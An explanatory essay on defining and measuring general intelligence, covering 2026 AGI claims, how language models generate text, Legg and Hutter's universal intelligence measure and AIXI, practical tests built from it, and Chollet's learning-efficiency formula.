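# Defining and Measuring General Intelligence, and the Dispute over Language Models as Statistical Predictors

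## What is meant by general intelligence, and how does a language model work?

General intelligence is the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks, including new ones. Researchers disagree about how wide the range must be and what counts as doing well, and some want a definition that doesn't refer to humans. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is general intelligence in an artificial system, and most people who use the term mean a system at or above the human level. Most of the argument is now about large language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT. These models learn from enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues. People also dispute whether "predicting text" adequately describes what they do.

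Both disputes intensified in September 2026. On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived." The rest of the post, which Times of Oman's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* (2026) quotes in full, congratulates OpenAI and mentions the roughly 100,000 Nvidia processors used for the training run and the 400,000 due next. Huang had already declared AGI in March, based on the popularity of AI agents, as TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points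 out. On an earnings call in August, he had called the milestone senseless and said that AGI was already here for certain tasks.

Neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed a week after the launch. Brockman came close to rejecting the idea of a definition. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) quotes a press report in which he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, a "mission concept or spiritual concept." Without a standard, nobody can say which facts about Astra would make the two executives right or wrong. A standard would not end the dispute, however, because many critics object to the kind of system Astra is. They regard a language model as a statistical device for continuing text, however well it scores on tests, while their opponents think it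 has become something closer to a general reasoner.

### How the meaning of the term drifted

Psychologists used the phrase "general intelligence" long before anyone applied it to machines. People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as arithmetic or puzzles with shapes. Psychologists summarise this tendency in a single statistical dimension, the general factor or *g*. A person's score on *g* ranks them against other people, but does not measure how many kinds of task they can handle. In AI, "general" has mostly meant this breadth of competence. A chess program can only play chess, while a general system could play chess, fill in a tax return and learn an unfamiliar game.

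The history of the term "AGI" connects the two senses. Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI and wanted a better title than "Real AI". Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the term appealed partly because it echoed the *g* factor and partly because it avoided "strong AI", which philosophers already used in discussing whether machines have minds. He was never fully happy with the word "general", since every real system has limitations and solves some kinds of problem better than others.

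Goertzel learned later that Mark Gubrud had used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article about nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud's definition, which an answer on Stack Exchange reproduces, sets a demanding standard based on human abilities. The machines must be at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and usable in practically any industrial or military job that now requires a human mind.

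Goertzel's circle treated generality and level of ability as separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. The first large language models were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything a person put to them in words. For that reason, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI arrived with them, as he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay. Musser reports this view in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* and describes how the two dimensions have since merged in popular use. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who now speak of AGI mean superintelligence, or are really asking whether the machine is conscious. Some older definitions therefore imply that AGI arrived several years ago, while others imply that today's systems still lack essential faculties.

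The term "AGI" also had contractual force for a time. Under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, certain exclusive rights lasted only until AGI was reached. Willison (2026) quotes a version that required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. According to OpenAI's announcement of those terms, a revenue-sharing arrangement would also end once the panel verified AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the companies dropped the clause in April 2026. By the time of the Astra briefing, Brockman could therefore use the term without affecting the agreement.

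OpenAI has published two definitions of AGI that do not obviously agree. Its charter describes "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while elsewhere it refers to "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A machine could meet the charter's condition by doing office work cheaply and well while performing very badly at unpaid tasks. Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticised both wordings in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). She said that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. She also asked which humans AI systems would have to be "generally smarter" than, at what tasks, and with what tools. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

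### Definition, measurement and mechanism

Arguments about AGI mix three questions: what general intelligence is, how to measure it, and what mechanism produces it. The reactions to Astra contain examples of each. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities, which presupposes that AGI means matching all of them. He also addressed measurement, saying that ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles on which Astra had scored highly, covers only one part of intelligence. He doubted that there would ever be a single test.

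In 2025 Tyler Austin Harper argued in *The Atlantic* that language models are not smart in any recognisably human sense, because they write by making "statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a polemical reply in The Argument, disputes that account of how the models work and also argues separately from what they can do. Harper's evidence is about how the models work, so he needs a further premise to reach a conclusion about intelligence, for instance that no system that works by guessing words could be intelligent. Johnson saw a similar gap in the opposite argument, between a high score on a particular test and the announcement of a new "era". She declined to call Astra AGI because she thought no definition or measure was stable enough to support the judgement.

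Some people define intelligence partly by how a system learns. Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the entire internet. It would be more compact than a person, would have read less, and would learn better. In Bach's view, two systems with identical scores could differ in intelligence if one needed far more experience to reach them.

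Definitions also differ in whether they use humans as the standard. Gubrud's does, and so do both of OpenAI's. Under such a definition, a machine qualifies if it does as well as a chosen group of people on a chosen range of tasks. This is appealing because everyone has a rough idea of what it means. But the result depends on which people are chosen, since a machine that matches average adults may not match specialists.

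The alternative is to specify a class of tasks, a rule for scoring success on each, and a weight for each task in the total. Any agent, whether a person, a crow or a program, then gets a score on the same scale, and "human level" is wherever people fall on it. Goertzel told Musser, "The human level is an arbitrary point." Legg, who supplied the term AGI, later proposed a definition of this sort with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Although the formula leaves humans out, someone still has to use judgement to choose the tasks and the weights.

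### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands, and builds rare words out of several pieces. The model itself is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. The function takes in a sequence of tokens and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities: if token *i* has the score *s<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is

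*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*s<sub>i</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*s<sub>j</sub>*),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Every token thus gets a probability above zero, and the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the text so far is "The ferry leaves at", and treat each word as one token. The numbers here are invented.

| Possible next token | Probability | Share of the line from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
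| noon | 0.30 | 0.00 to 0.30 |
| six | 0.22 | 0.30 to 0.52 |
| dawn | 0.12 | 0.52 to 0.64 |
| the | 0.06 | 0.64 to 0.70 |
| all other tokens together | 0.30 | 0.70 to 1.00 |

To choose a token, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose stretch of that range contains the number. Suppose it draws 0.41, which falls in the stretch for "six". The text becomes "The ferry leaves at six", and the software feeds all of it back into the function. The new probabilities might be 0.50 for a full stop, 0.20 for "o'clock" and 0.30 for everything else. A second draw picks the full stop. The probability of this exact continuation was 0.22 × 0.50 = 0.11. A first draw of 0.12 would have produced "noon" instead. The cycle repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of its text.

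Operators can adjust how random the choice of token is by dividing all the scores by a number called the temperature before applying the formula. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 concentrates them on the most likely tokens. The software can also skip the random draw and always choose the most likely token, so it would complete the ferry sentence with "noon" every time.

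The weights get their values from training, and the first and longest phase is pretraining. The model starts with random weights and processes a vast body of text, much of it from the web. At each position it assigns probabilities to the next token, and the training program computes a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the document has "noon" after "The ferry leaves at", and the model gave "noon" a probability of 0.30, the penalty is −ln 0.30, or about 1.20. With a probability of 0.40, the penalty would have been about 0.92. The program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. Modern pretraining repeats this over trillions of tokens.

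This training produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The Argument demonstrates this with GPT-2, an early and weak OpenAI model. Given the words "who was the president in 1880", GPT-2 continued in the style of a history book, inventing a passage about a president who resigned and later entered Congress. According to the article, a fragment like this in ordinary text usually leads to more text about the person, and seldom to a name.

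Developers therefore train the model further. In instruction tuning, it learns from examples of requests followed by suitable responses. In reinforcement learning, it writes whole answers, and a person, another model or an automatic check scores them. For example, if the prompt now contains a timetable with one departure, at six, and asks when the ferry leaves, the model might write eight answers, of which five give six o'clock and three give noon. A checker rewards the five, and the training program adjusts the weights so that the tokens in rewarded answers become more probable. After many such rounds, the model might give "six" a probability of 0.95, up from about 0.60. According to Times of Oman, OpenAI attributes Astra to work across pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend). Fried notes that OpenAI told reporters Astra was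 its first model for which other models played a significant part in supervising the training.

Recent models also write out reasoning before they answer. If a user asks when a ferry that leaves at 5:35 will arrive after a 50-minute crossing, a model may first write that 25 minutes take it to six o'clock and that 25 remain, and then answer 6:25. The model generates these intermediate tokens through the same cycle of probabilities and draws. They become part of the input, so the model can use them to compute the answer instead of producing it in one step. Developers use reinforcement learning to encourage reasoning that ends in correct answers.

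A model also uses tools through text. It writes a request in an agreed format, for example to search the web or run a program. Software around the model, often called a harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. The Argument describes a session in which the author told Claude, a model made by Anthropic, that a modified video game had crashed. Claude found the latest screenshot on the computer, read the error message in it and repaired the code. The weights normally stay fixed during such a session, while the model's input, which is text and sometimes images, changes from one step to the next.

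### "Stochastic inference engine"

Some people sum this up by calling a language model a stochastic inference engine. "Stochastic" refers to the random draw, and "inference" to working out probabilities for what comes next from what has come before, although engineers also use "inference" simply to mean running a model after training. The phrase is not a standard technical term. Computer scientists have long used "inference engine" to mean the part of an expert system, an older kind of AI program, that applies logical rules to stored facts.

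It accurately describes the cycle of probabilities and draws at every step of the ferry example, before and after reinforcement learning. It does not explain how the function arrives at 0.95 for "six". The function could be matching the prompt to similar strings in its training text, working out what the timetable implies, or doing some mixture of the two.

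## Can intelligence be defined as success across all possible environments?

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition of intelligence that doesn't use humans as the standard. It depends only on what an agent achieves, not on what goes on inside it.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from what experts had already written about human intelligence. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) puts the number of definitions surveyed at about 70, and the 2007 paper quotes ten that take a similar view. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test, wrote of "the faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances". Others wrote of solving new problems, profiting from experience, or getting what one wants out of life. Legg and Hutter noticed that all ten describe an individual dealing with something outside itself.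 Words such as "success" and "profit" imply a goal, and the emphasis on learning implies that the individual doesn't fully know the situation in advance. Legg and Hutter condensed these features into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

Some of the definitions Legg and Hutter surveyed don't fit theirs as neatly. The psychologist Lewis Terman defined intelligence as the ability to think abstractly, and a statement signed by 52 experts lists reasoning, planning and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter answer that such capacities matter because they help an agent reach its goals, so a definition based on results covers them without listing them. A reader who thinks intelligence lies in how an agent thinks will disagree even before the mathematics is introduced.

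### Building the formula

In the sentence, an agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever responds to its actions. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins each round and the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up. A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent, the guess is its action, the fallen coins are its observation, and the dollar is its reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess 1, which is right half the time. If the coins were heavily biased, an agent that kept count of the results would learn to guess 0 or 2.

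Formally, an agent π is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, given everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is a rule that assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward. The definition doesn't limit how the agent works, so a person pressing keys on a keyboard would qualify.

Rewards take the place of instructions. An examiner can't explain a task to a rat or assume that an arbitrary machine understands language, but can reward the right behaviour. The goal is therefore part of the environment. One environment rewards winning at chess, another rewards finding the way out of a maze, and the agent has to discover what each one rewards.

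The next step is to score the agent in each environment. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. Researchers usually settle such cases by discounting later rewards at a fixed rate, but that rate also determines how far ahead it is worth planning. With a factor of 0.95 per round, it is worth planning only about 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose rewards cannot total more than 1. An agent's value *V* in an environment is then its expected total reward, a number between 0 and 1.

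The "wide range" includes every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Random environments qualify, since a program can calculate the odds of a coin toss without predicting the result. There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all count equally in an average, and the formula needs weights.

Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests depend on the same principle. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the polynomial 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 produces the same four numbers and continues with 58. The formula gives simple environments more weight than complex ones so that it favours agents that apply the razor.

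Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*. This is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a typical random string of that length has no description much shorter than itself. For an environment, *K* is the length of the shortest program that specifies it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment of complexity *K* has the weight 2<sup>−*K*</sup>. The whole formula, with *E* as the set of environments, is

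Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈*E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> *V*<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>.

Legg and Hutter call Υ(π), pronounced "upsilon of pi", the universal intelligence of the agent π. To calculate it, one multiplies the agent's expected reward in each environment by that environment's weight and adds up the products.

Complexity is different from difficulty. An environment can be highly complex and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so even an agent that does nothing will score perfectly in it.

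The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. So does Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played championship chess, because chess is only one environment and not among the simplest. A basic learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation beats both, because it can exploit regularities almost anywhere. But it fails in an environment that rewards the agent only for doing the opposite of what it did last time, because it doesn't remember its previous action. An agent with a longer memory succeeds there. An agent that also looks further ahead scores higher still, for example in a playground where resting brings a small reward, climbing the slide brings none, and sliding down brings a large one.

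### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, achieves the highest possible score. It extends Solomonoff prediction, an idealised method of predicting sequences, to agents that also act. At the start, AIXI treats every computable environment as a candidate for its own, with weight 2<sup>−*K*</sup>. As observations arrive, it shifts weight towards the candidates that predicted them well. Before each action, it considers every possible future under every remaining candidate and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

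AIXI thus maximises its average reward over all computable environments, weighted by 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, and universal intelligence is that same average. Jan Leike states this equivalence as a formal proposition in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), and calls it unsurprising given how the measure is defined. Legg and Hutter also acknowledge that they derived their measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence that the measure captures intelligence. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate *K* for every object, and even if one could, the sums over possible futures would be far too large to compute in practice.

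### Dependence on the reference machine

*K* is defined relative to a chosen reference machine, and this choice can change which agent scores highest. Suppose only three environments exist, A, B and C. On one machine, their shortest programs are 2, 3 and 5 bits long. On another, they are 5, 3 and 2 bits long.

| Environment | Complexity on machine 1 | Weight | Complexity on machine 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
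| A | 2 | 0.250 | 5 | 0.031 |
| B | 3 | 0.125 | 3 | 0.125 |
| C | 5 | 0.031 | 2 | 0.250 |

A generalist earns 0.5 in each environment, while a specialist earns 1 in C and nothing in A or B. On machine 1, the generalist scores 0.5 × (0.250 + 0.125 + 0.031) = 0.203 and the specialist scores 0.031. On machine 2, with the same agents and environments, the generalist still scores 0.203 but the specialist scores 0.250, so their ranking reverses.

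A task that takes one line in one programming language may take a page in another, and reference machines differ in the same way. Legg and Veness give the example of a machine resembling Lisp, a language built around lists. Environments that are easy to describe with lists would have short programs on it and dominate the score. A machine resembling Prolog, a language for logical rules, would favour environments with a logical structure.

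A well-known theorem limits the disagreement. Any universal machine can imitate any other by first running a translation program, so two machines' values of *K* can differ by at most the length of the translator. A difference of 100 bits hardly matters when the object is a file of a million bits. But *K* is an exponent in the formula for universal intelligence, so the 3-bit difference in the example changed a weight by a factor of 8, and a 100-bit difference would change it by a factor of about 10<sup>30</sup>.

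Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how bad this can get. They use a version of the measure with discounted rewards, and describe their results as "entirely negative". For any policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing, they construct a reference machine that gives a very large weight to one particular environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent keeps to the policy, but gives no reward ever again after the first departure from it. An agent that keeps to the policy never finds out whether it is in this environment, because the environment looks exactly like an ordinary one until the agent departs. If AIXI takes its weights from this machine, it will keep to the policy for as long as the expected reward from the policy stays above some tiny amount.

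An AIXI built on the rigged machine can score close to the minimum when measured on an ordinary machine, because the policy it keeps following may be terrible. If the rigged machine supplies the measure's weights, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter can also rig the measure against a particular AIXI directly. They work out its first action and put 99.9% of the weight on an environment where that action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. This AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and every agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999.

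It is difficult to solve this problem by banning contrived machines, because it is hard to say which ones are contrived. One possible test is to require a short translator between the machine and some standard one, but Leike and Hutter's rigged machine can pass it. For a threshold of 0.001, their machine needs at most 10 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The translator in the other direction has to contain the policy, which is short if the policy is to do nothing. The test also requires choosing a standard machine first. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller tried to find natural machines from how easily each one simulates the others, and proved that the stable distribution he was looking for doesn't exist.

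Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the ranking of agents can depend on the choice of machine, but they expected the effect to be small for highly capable agents if the machine was simple. The later theorems do not rule this out, because they concern machines deliberately constructed to produce bad results. They do show that the formula cannot rank agents until someone chooses a machine, and nobody has found a principle for choosing one. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

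### Computation, reward and cost

Since no program can calculate *K* for every environment, nobody can work out an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is separate from a test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. In mathematics, a random sequence has no regularity that would allow it to be compressed. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice people run statistical tests. If mathematicians had defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all, and it would count as random. The comparison is a fair defence of the definition, but any practical result about Υ rests on an approximation, which needs its own defence.

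Another complaint is that the formula reduces every goal to collecting reward. Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, problem or test fits the scheme, because the environment can give rewards for anything. They admit that the scheme is unrealistic in that the physical world gives out no rewards, and people interpret events as good or bad inside their own bodies. But if an agent controlled its own rewards, it could give itself the maximum all the time, and the measure would become meaningless. They suggest that a more accurate version would have a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent.

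The formula also leaves out how much computing an agent does. An agent that looked up answers in an impossibly large table would score as well as one that worked them out. Legg and Hutter accept this and say they "simply do not care" whether an agent is efficient. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person for having a smaller brain. The measure has no separate term for learning efficiency, but it does favour agents that need little experience, because slow learners miss rewards.

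José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, object to leaving computation out of the definition. They point out that in an interactive test, it seems odd to rate a very slow agent as equal to a very quick one with the same results. Ignoring computation also makes intelligence look easier to build than it is, since trying every possibility would then be an acceptable method. The rat example shows that people don't mark intelligence down for a large brain, but it doesn't answer this objection. An agent that needs a thousand years to choose each action would fail in almost any situation that changes before it acts, and Legg and Hutter's scheme misses this because its environments stay paused until the agent acts.

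### Are simple environments more likely?

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski, who study decisions made with incomplete data, object to the weights. They welcome judging an agent by its decisions in a wide range of environments, but they reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They find "simplicity" too vague, since people differ enormously in what they call simple. They also know of no serious foundation for believing that simple environments or hypotheses are more likely to be true. In their view, science suggests that simple and complex things exist side by side. For example, elementary particles make up galaxies, and individual people make up families and nations. They agree that machine learning has practical reasons to prefer simple models, such as needing less computation and predicting new data better,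 but those reasons don't require the world itself to be simple.

Kolmogorov complexity partly answers the charge of vagueness, because once someone has picked a reference machine, it defines simplicity exactly. But people who disagree about what is simple can each pick a machine that suits their view, so they end up disagreeing about which machine to use.

Part of the reply to the other charge is mathematical. Only finitely many environments have a complexity below any given number of bits, so if the weights are to have a finite total, they must shrink towards zero as complexity grows, whatever anyone believes about the world. (Because the weights are unequal, Legg and Hutter also say that the standard no-free-lunch theorems, which average over all problems equally, don't apply to their measure.) But the weights don't have to halve with every bit. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention schemes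 in which they fall very slowly, or stay level up to some threshold. The halving rule therefore needs a separate justification. Legg and Hutter argue that using Occam's razor is rational, which Dominitz and Manski deny.

One could also try to do without weights. Decision theory, the framework that Dominitz and Manski prefer, begins by eliminating dominated options, those for which some alternative is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. This works well when there are few possible states. But Leike and Hutter proved that no policy is dominated across all computable environments, so this step eliminates nothing. For any policy, however foolish, and any rival that acts differently, there is some environment where the policy earns more reward than the rival. A single ranking of agents over so large a class therefore requires weighting the environments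 or leaving some out.

### Turning the definition into a test

Hernández-Orallo had built a test from similar mathematics in the late 1990s. His C-test consists of letter series graded by complexity. An easy one, rated 9, runs a, d, g, j and continues with m. A harder one, rated 14, runs c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d and continues with d. People's results correlated strongly with their IQ scores. Later work showed that specialised programs could do reasonably well on some typical IQ questions, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe took this to confirm that the C-test had important limits too. The test also measured only prediction, since the person taking it could not influence what came next.

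Hernández-Orallo and Dowe tried to make Legg and Hutter's interactive definition practical and found a problem with how it weights environments. They estimated that the 16 or so simplest environments carry about 95% of the total weight. Many of these are useless for comparing agents, such as an environment that always returns the same observation and reward. With these weights, an agent that was brilliant at hard tasks but bad at trivial ones would get a low score.

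Their proposal, the anytime intelligence test, replaces *K* with a version that a computer can calculate, which adds the logarithm of the environment's slowest response time to the length of its program. Environments that take hours to respond therefore count as complex. The test uses only environments where the agent's choices can always affect its rewards within a set number of steps. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and every environment is balanced so that random behaviour earns 0 on average.

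One of their examples has three buttons, each paired with a cell. In every round, a white ball lies in one cell and a black ball in another. Pressing the white ball's button earns two bananas, scored as 1. The empty cell's button earns one banana, scored as 0, and the black ball's button earns none, scored as −1. In their version, the black ball never lies in the first cell, and the white ball lies there half the time. An agent averages 0 if it presses at random, 0.5 if it always presses the first button, and 1 if it always presses the white ball's button.

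The test starts with very simple environments and short periods in each, then adjusts both to the agent's level. The examiner can stop at any time and get an estimate, which becomes more reliable as the test goes on. Because the test is timed, an agent could cheat by acting at random until it got lucky, then stopping to keep its good average. To prevent this, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe count fewer of an agent's actions the longer it stays idle. If it stops halfway through the allotted time, only the first half of its actions count, and if it never resumes, its score approaches 0.

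Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and others, in work led by Javier Insa-Cabrera, then compared people on a related interactive test with Q-learning, a simple standard algorithm that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. People did no better than the algorithm. According to Legg and Veness, the environments had 3, 6 or 9 states with random connections between them, and the places that gave rewards and punishments followed a fixed random path. Legg and Veness suspect that such random patterns suit algorithms better than people. If so, the result reflects the sample of environments more than human intelligence. A convinced supporter of universal intelligence could also accept the result as a valid measurement. Legg and Hutter had wondered whether people would score very high, given how much of the brain is specialised for the human senses.

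Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original formula. To measure an agent's Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ, they generate environments from random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction that produces random output. A random string of symbols is more likely to form a given short program than a given long one, so simple environments turn up more often without anyone having to calculate *K*. The agent's AIQ is its average reward over the sample. Legg and Veness reverse the signs of the rewards in half of the programs, so an agent that acts at random has an AIQ of zero. No general method can determine whether a program will ever finish, so they discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps to respond.

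They tested six kinds of agent, using 10,000 sampled programs per test for all but the slowest. In trials of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in the expected order. From lowest to highest, they were a random agent, one that tracked only the average reward of each action, three versions of Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. In shorter trials, MC-AIXI no longer ranked first because it learned slowly. Giving it more time to plan each move consistently raised its score.

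Legg and Veness tested agents whose ranking they thought they knew, so the experiment could have discredited the measure but couldn't do much to establish it. They acknowledge that no experiment can prove an intelligence test correct. They also varied the reference machine, BF, by changing the number of symbols on its tape and the order of its outputs. The results stayed qualitatively the same, but these are small changes to one machine. They find it somewhat encouraging that BF was the first and only machine they tried, and they say that others will have to be tested. They did not test people, and their results come from agents far simpler than today's language models.

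### Two recent alternatives

Kei-Sing Ng thinks the scheme of agents and rewards fits some systems poorly. A program that generates images, for example, has no obvious environment or reward. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) instead defines intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and generate more examples of it. The concept may be abstract, so an intelligent system given a horse as an example of a means of transport might come up with a car.

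To make this exact, Ng uses distinguishers, which are judges or programs that give each item a number between 0 and 1. A scoring rule σ, such as the average, summarises the numbers for the original set *S* and for the generated set *Ŝ*. The result is the largest gap that any distinguisher *f* in the chosen family *F* can find:

Δ(*S*, *Ŝ*) = sup<sub>*f*∈*F*</sub> | σ({*f*(*x*) : *x* ∈ *S*}) − σ({*f*(*x*′) : *x*′ ∈ *Ŝ*}) |.

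If Δ is no larger than a tolerance ε, the system is ε-intelligent with respect to that concept. Ng's example is ChatGPT imitating frames from the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. In an illustration with invented numbers, human judges give genuine frames an average authenticity score of 0.90 and the imitations 0.84. The gap is 0.06, so the system passes at a tolerance of 0.10. If a program that detects traces of computer generation is added and scores the two sets 0.95 and 0.20, the gap becomes 0.75 and the same images fail.

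A measurement would thus require a concept, a set of genuine examples, a scoring rule and a family of distinguishers. Ng adds that the distinguishers must have a margin of error smaller than ε, because an examiner can't verify a performance finer than their own judgement. The choice of distinguishers matters as the choice of reference machine does for Legg and Hutter, and if the distinguishers are people, the measure again depends on a human standard. The formula also gives a perfect result to a system that merely copies the originals. Ng accepts that systems relying on memory can be intelligent, and treats learning as a separate matter. Each result concerns a single concept, so a measure of general intelligence would need a range of concepts and some way of weighting them, which the formula doesn't provide.

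In *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), Joseph Chen of the University of Tokyo seeks a definition that has the same meaning whether one compares two people, two AI systems, or a person with an AI system. Chen uses a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that when scientists replace an everyday notion with an exact one, the replacement can be more or less satisfactory but not strictly right or wrong. For instance, zoologists stopped counting whales as fish because the narrower category was more useful to them. Carnap's criteria are similarity to the everyday notion, exactness, fruitfulness for science, and simplicity. Chen applies them to six existing definitions, including IQ scores, reward maximisation and learning efficiency, and prefers the one based on the ability to predict, but thinks it doesn't explain how predictions lead to behaviour and benefits. Chen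 therefore proposes the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, which defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and the ability to benefit from those predictions, which Chen calls "gainability".

Testing the predictive half would require a set of events to forecast and a rule for scoring the forecasts. Someone would have to choose the events, and a set made up of weather, share prices and football results would rank forecasters differently from one made up of chemical reactions. For the other half, the examiner would have to separate good use of a forecast from the forecast itself, for example by giving several agents the same prediction of rain and seeing which of them move the hay indoors. The examiner would then have to decide what counts as a benefit for each agent, which is defined by reward in Legg and Hutter's formula. A single score would also need a rule for combining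 the halves, to determine whether an excellent forecaster who never acts is more or less intelligent than a mediocre one who uses every forecast.

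## Can intelligence be defined as learning efficiency, and do the ARC puzzles measure it?

Universal intelligence and its variants rate an agent by its results. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that results are little evidence of intelligence unless one also knows what went into them, because developers can produce skill at almost any fixed task by building in knowledge, as Deep Blue's programmers did, or by supplying more practice. A program that stored the right reply to every position in a game would play perfectly without learning anything, and a small change to the rules could make it useless. Chollet credits the skill of such a program to the people who made it.

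He therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains across a range of tasks for a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience. Skill counts for more when the tasks differ greatly from what the system practised on.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet measures the ingredients in bits, using Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose the shortest program that plays a certain card game to the required standard is 1,000 bits long. The learner's priors, *P*, are the share of those bits it has at the start. Its experience, *E*, is the share it receives during practice, added up round by round. Information counts each time it comes up until the learner has absorbed it. The generalisation difficulty, *GD*, is the share of the full solution still missing from the shortest program that does as well as possible in the practice rounds.

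For one task and one course of practice, the score is *GD* / (*P* + *E*). In this invented example, two learners end up playing the card game equally well.

| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant knowledge at the start | 100 bits, *P* = 0.1 | 300 bits, *P* = 0.3 |
| Information received in practice | 300 bits, *E* = 0.3 | 500 bits, *E* = 0.5 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.6 | 0.6 |
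| Score | 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 | 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 |

A is twice as intelligent as B on this task, because it started with less built-in knowledge and needed less practice. A program with the whole solution built in (*P* = 1, *E* = 0) would play just as well but score 0.6, the lowest of the three.

The full formula averages such scores over many tasks:

*I* = Avg<sub>*T*</sub> [ ω<sub>*T*</sub> θ<sub>*T*</sub> Σ<sub>*C*</sub> *p<sub>C</sub>* · *GD<sub>T,C</sub>* / (*P<sub>T</sub>* + *E<sub>T,C</sub>*) ].

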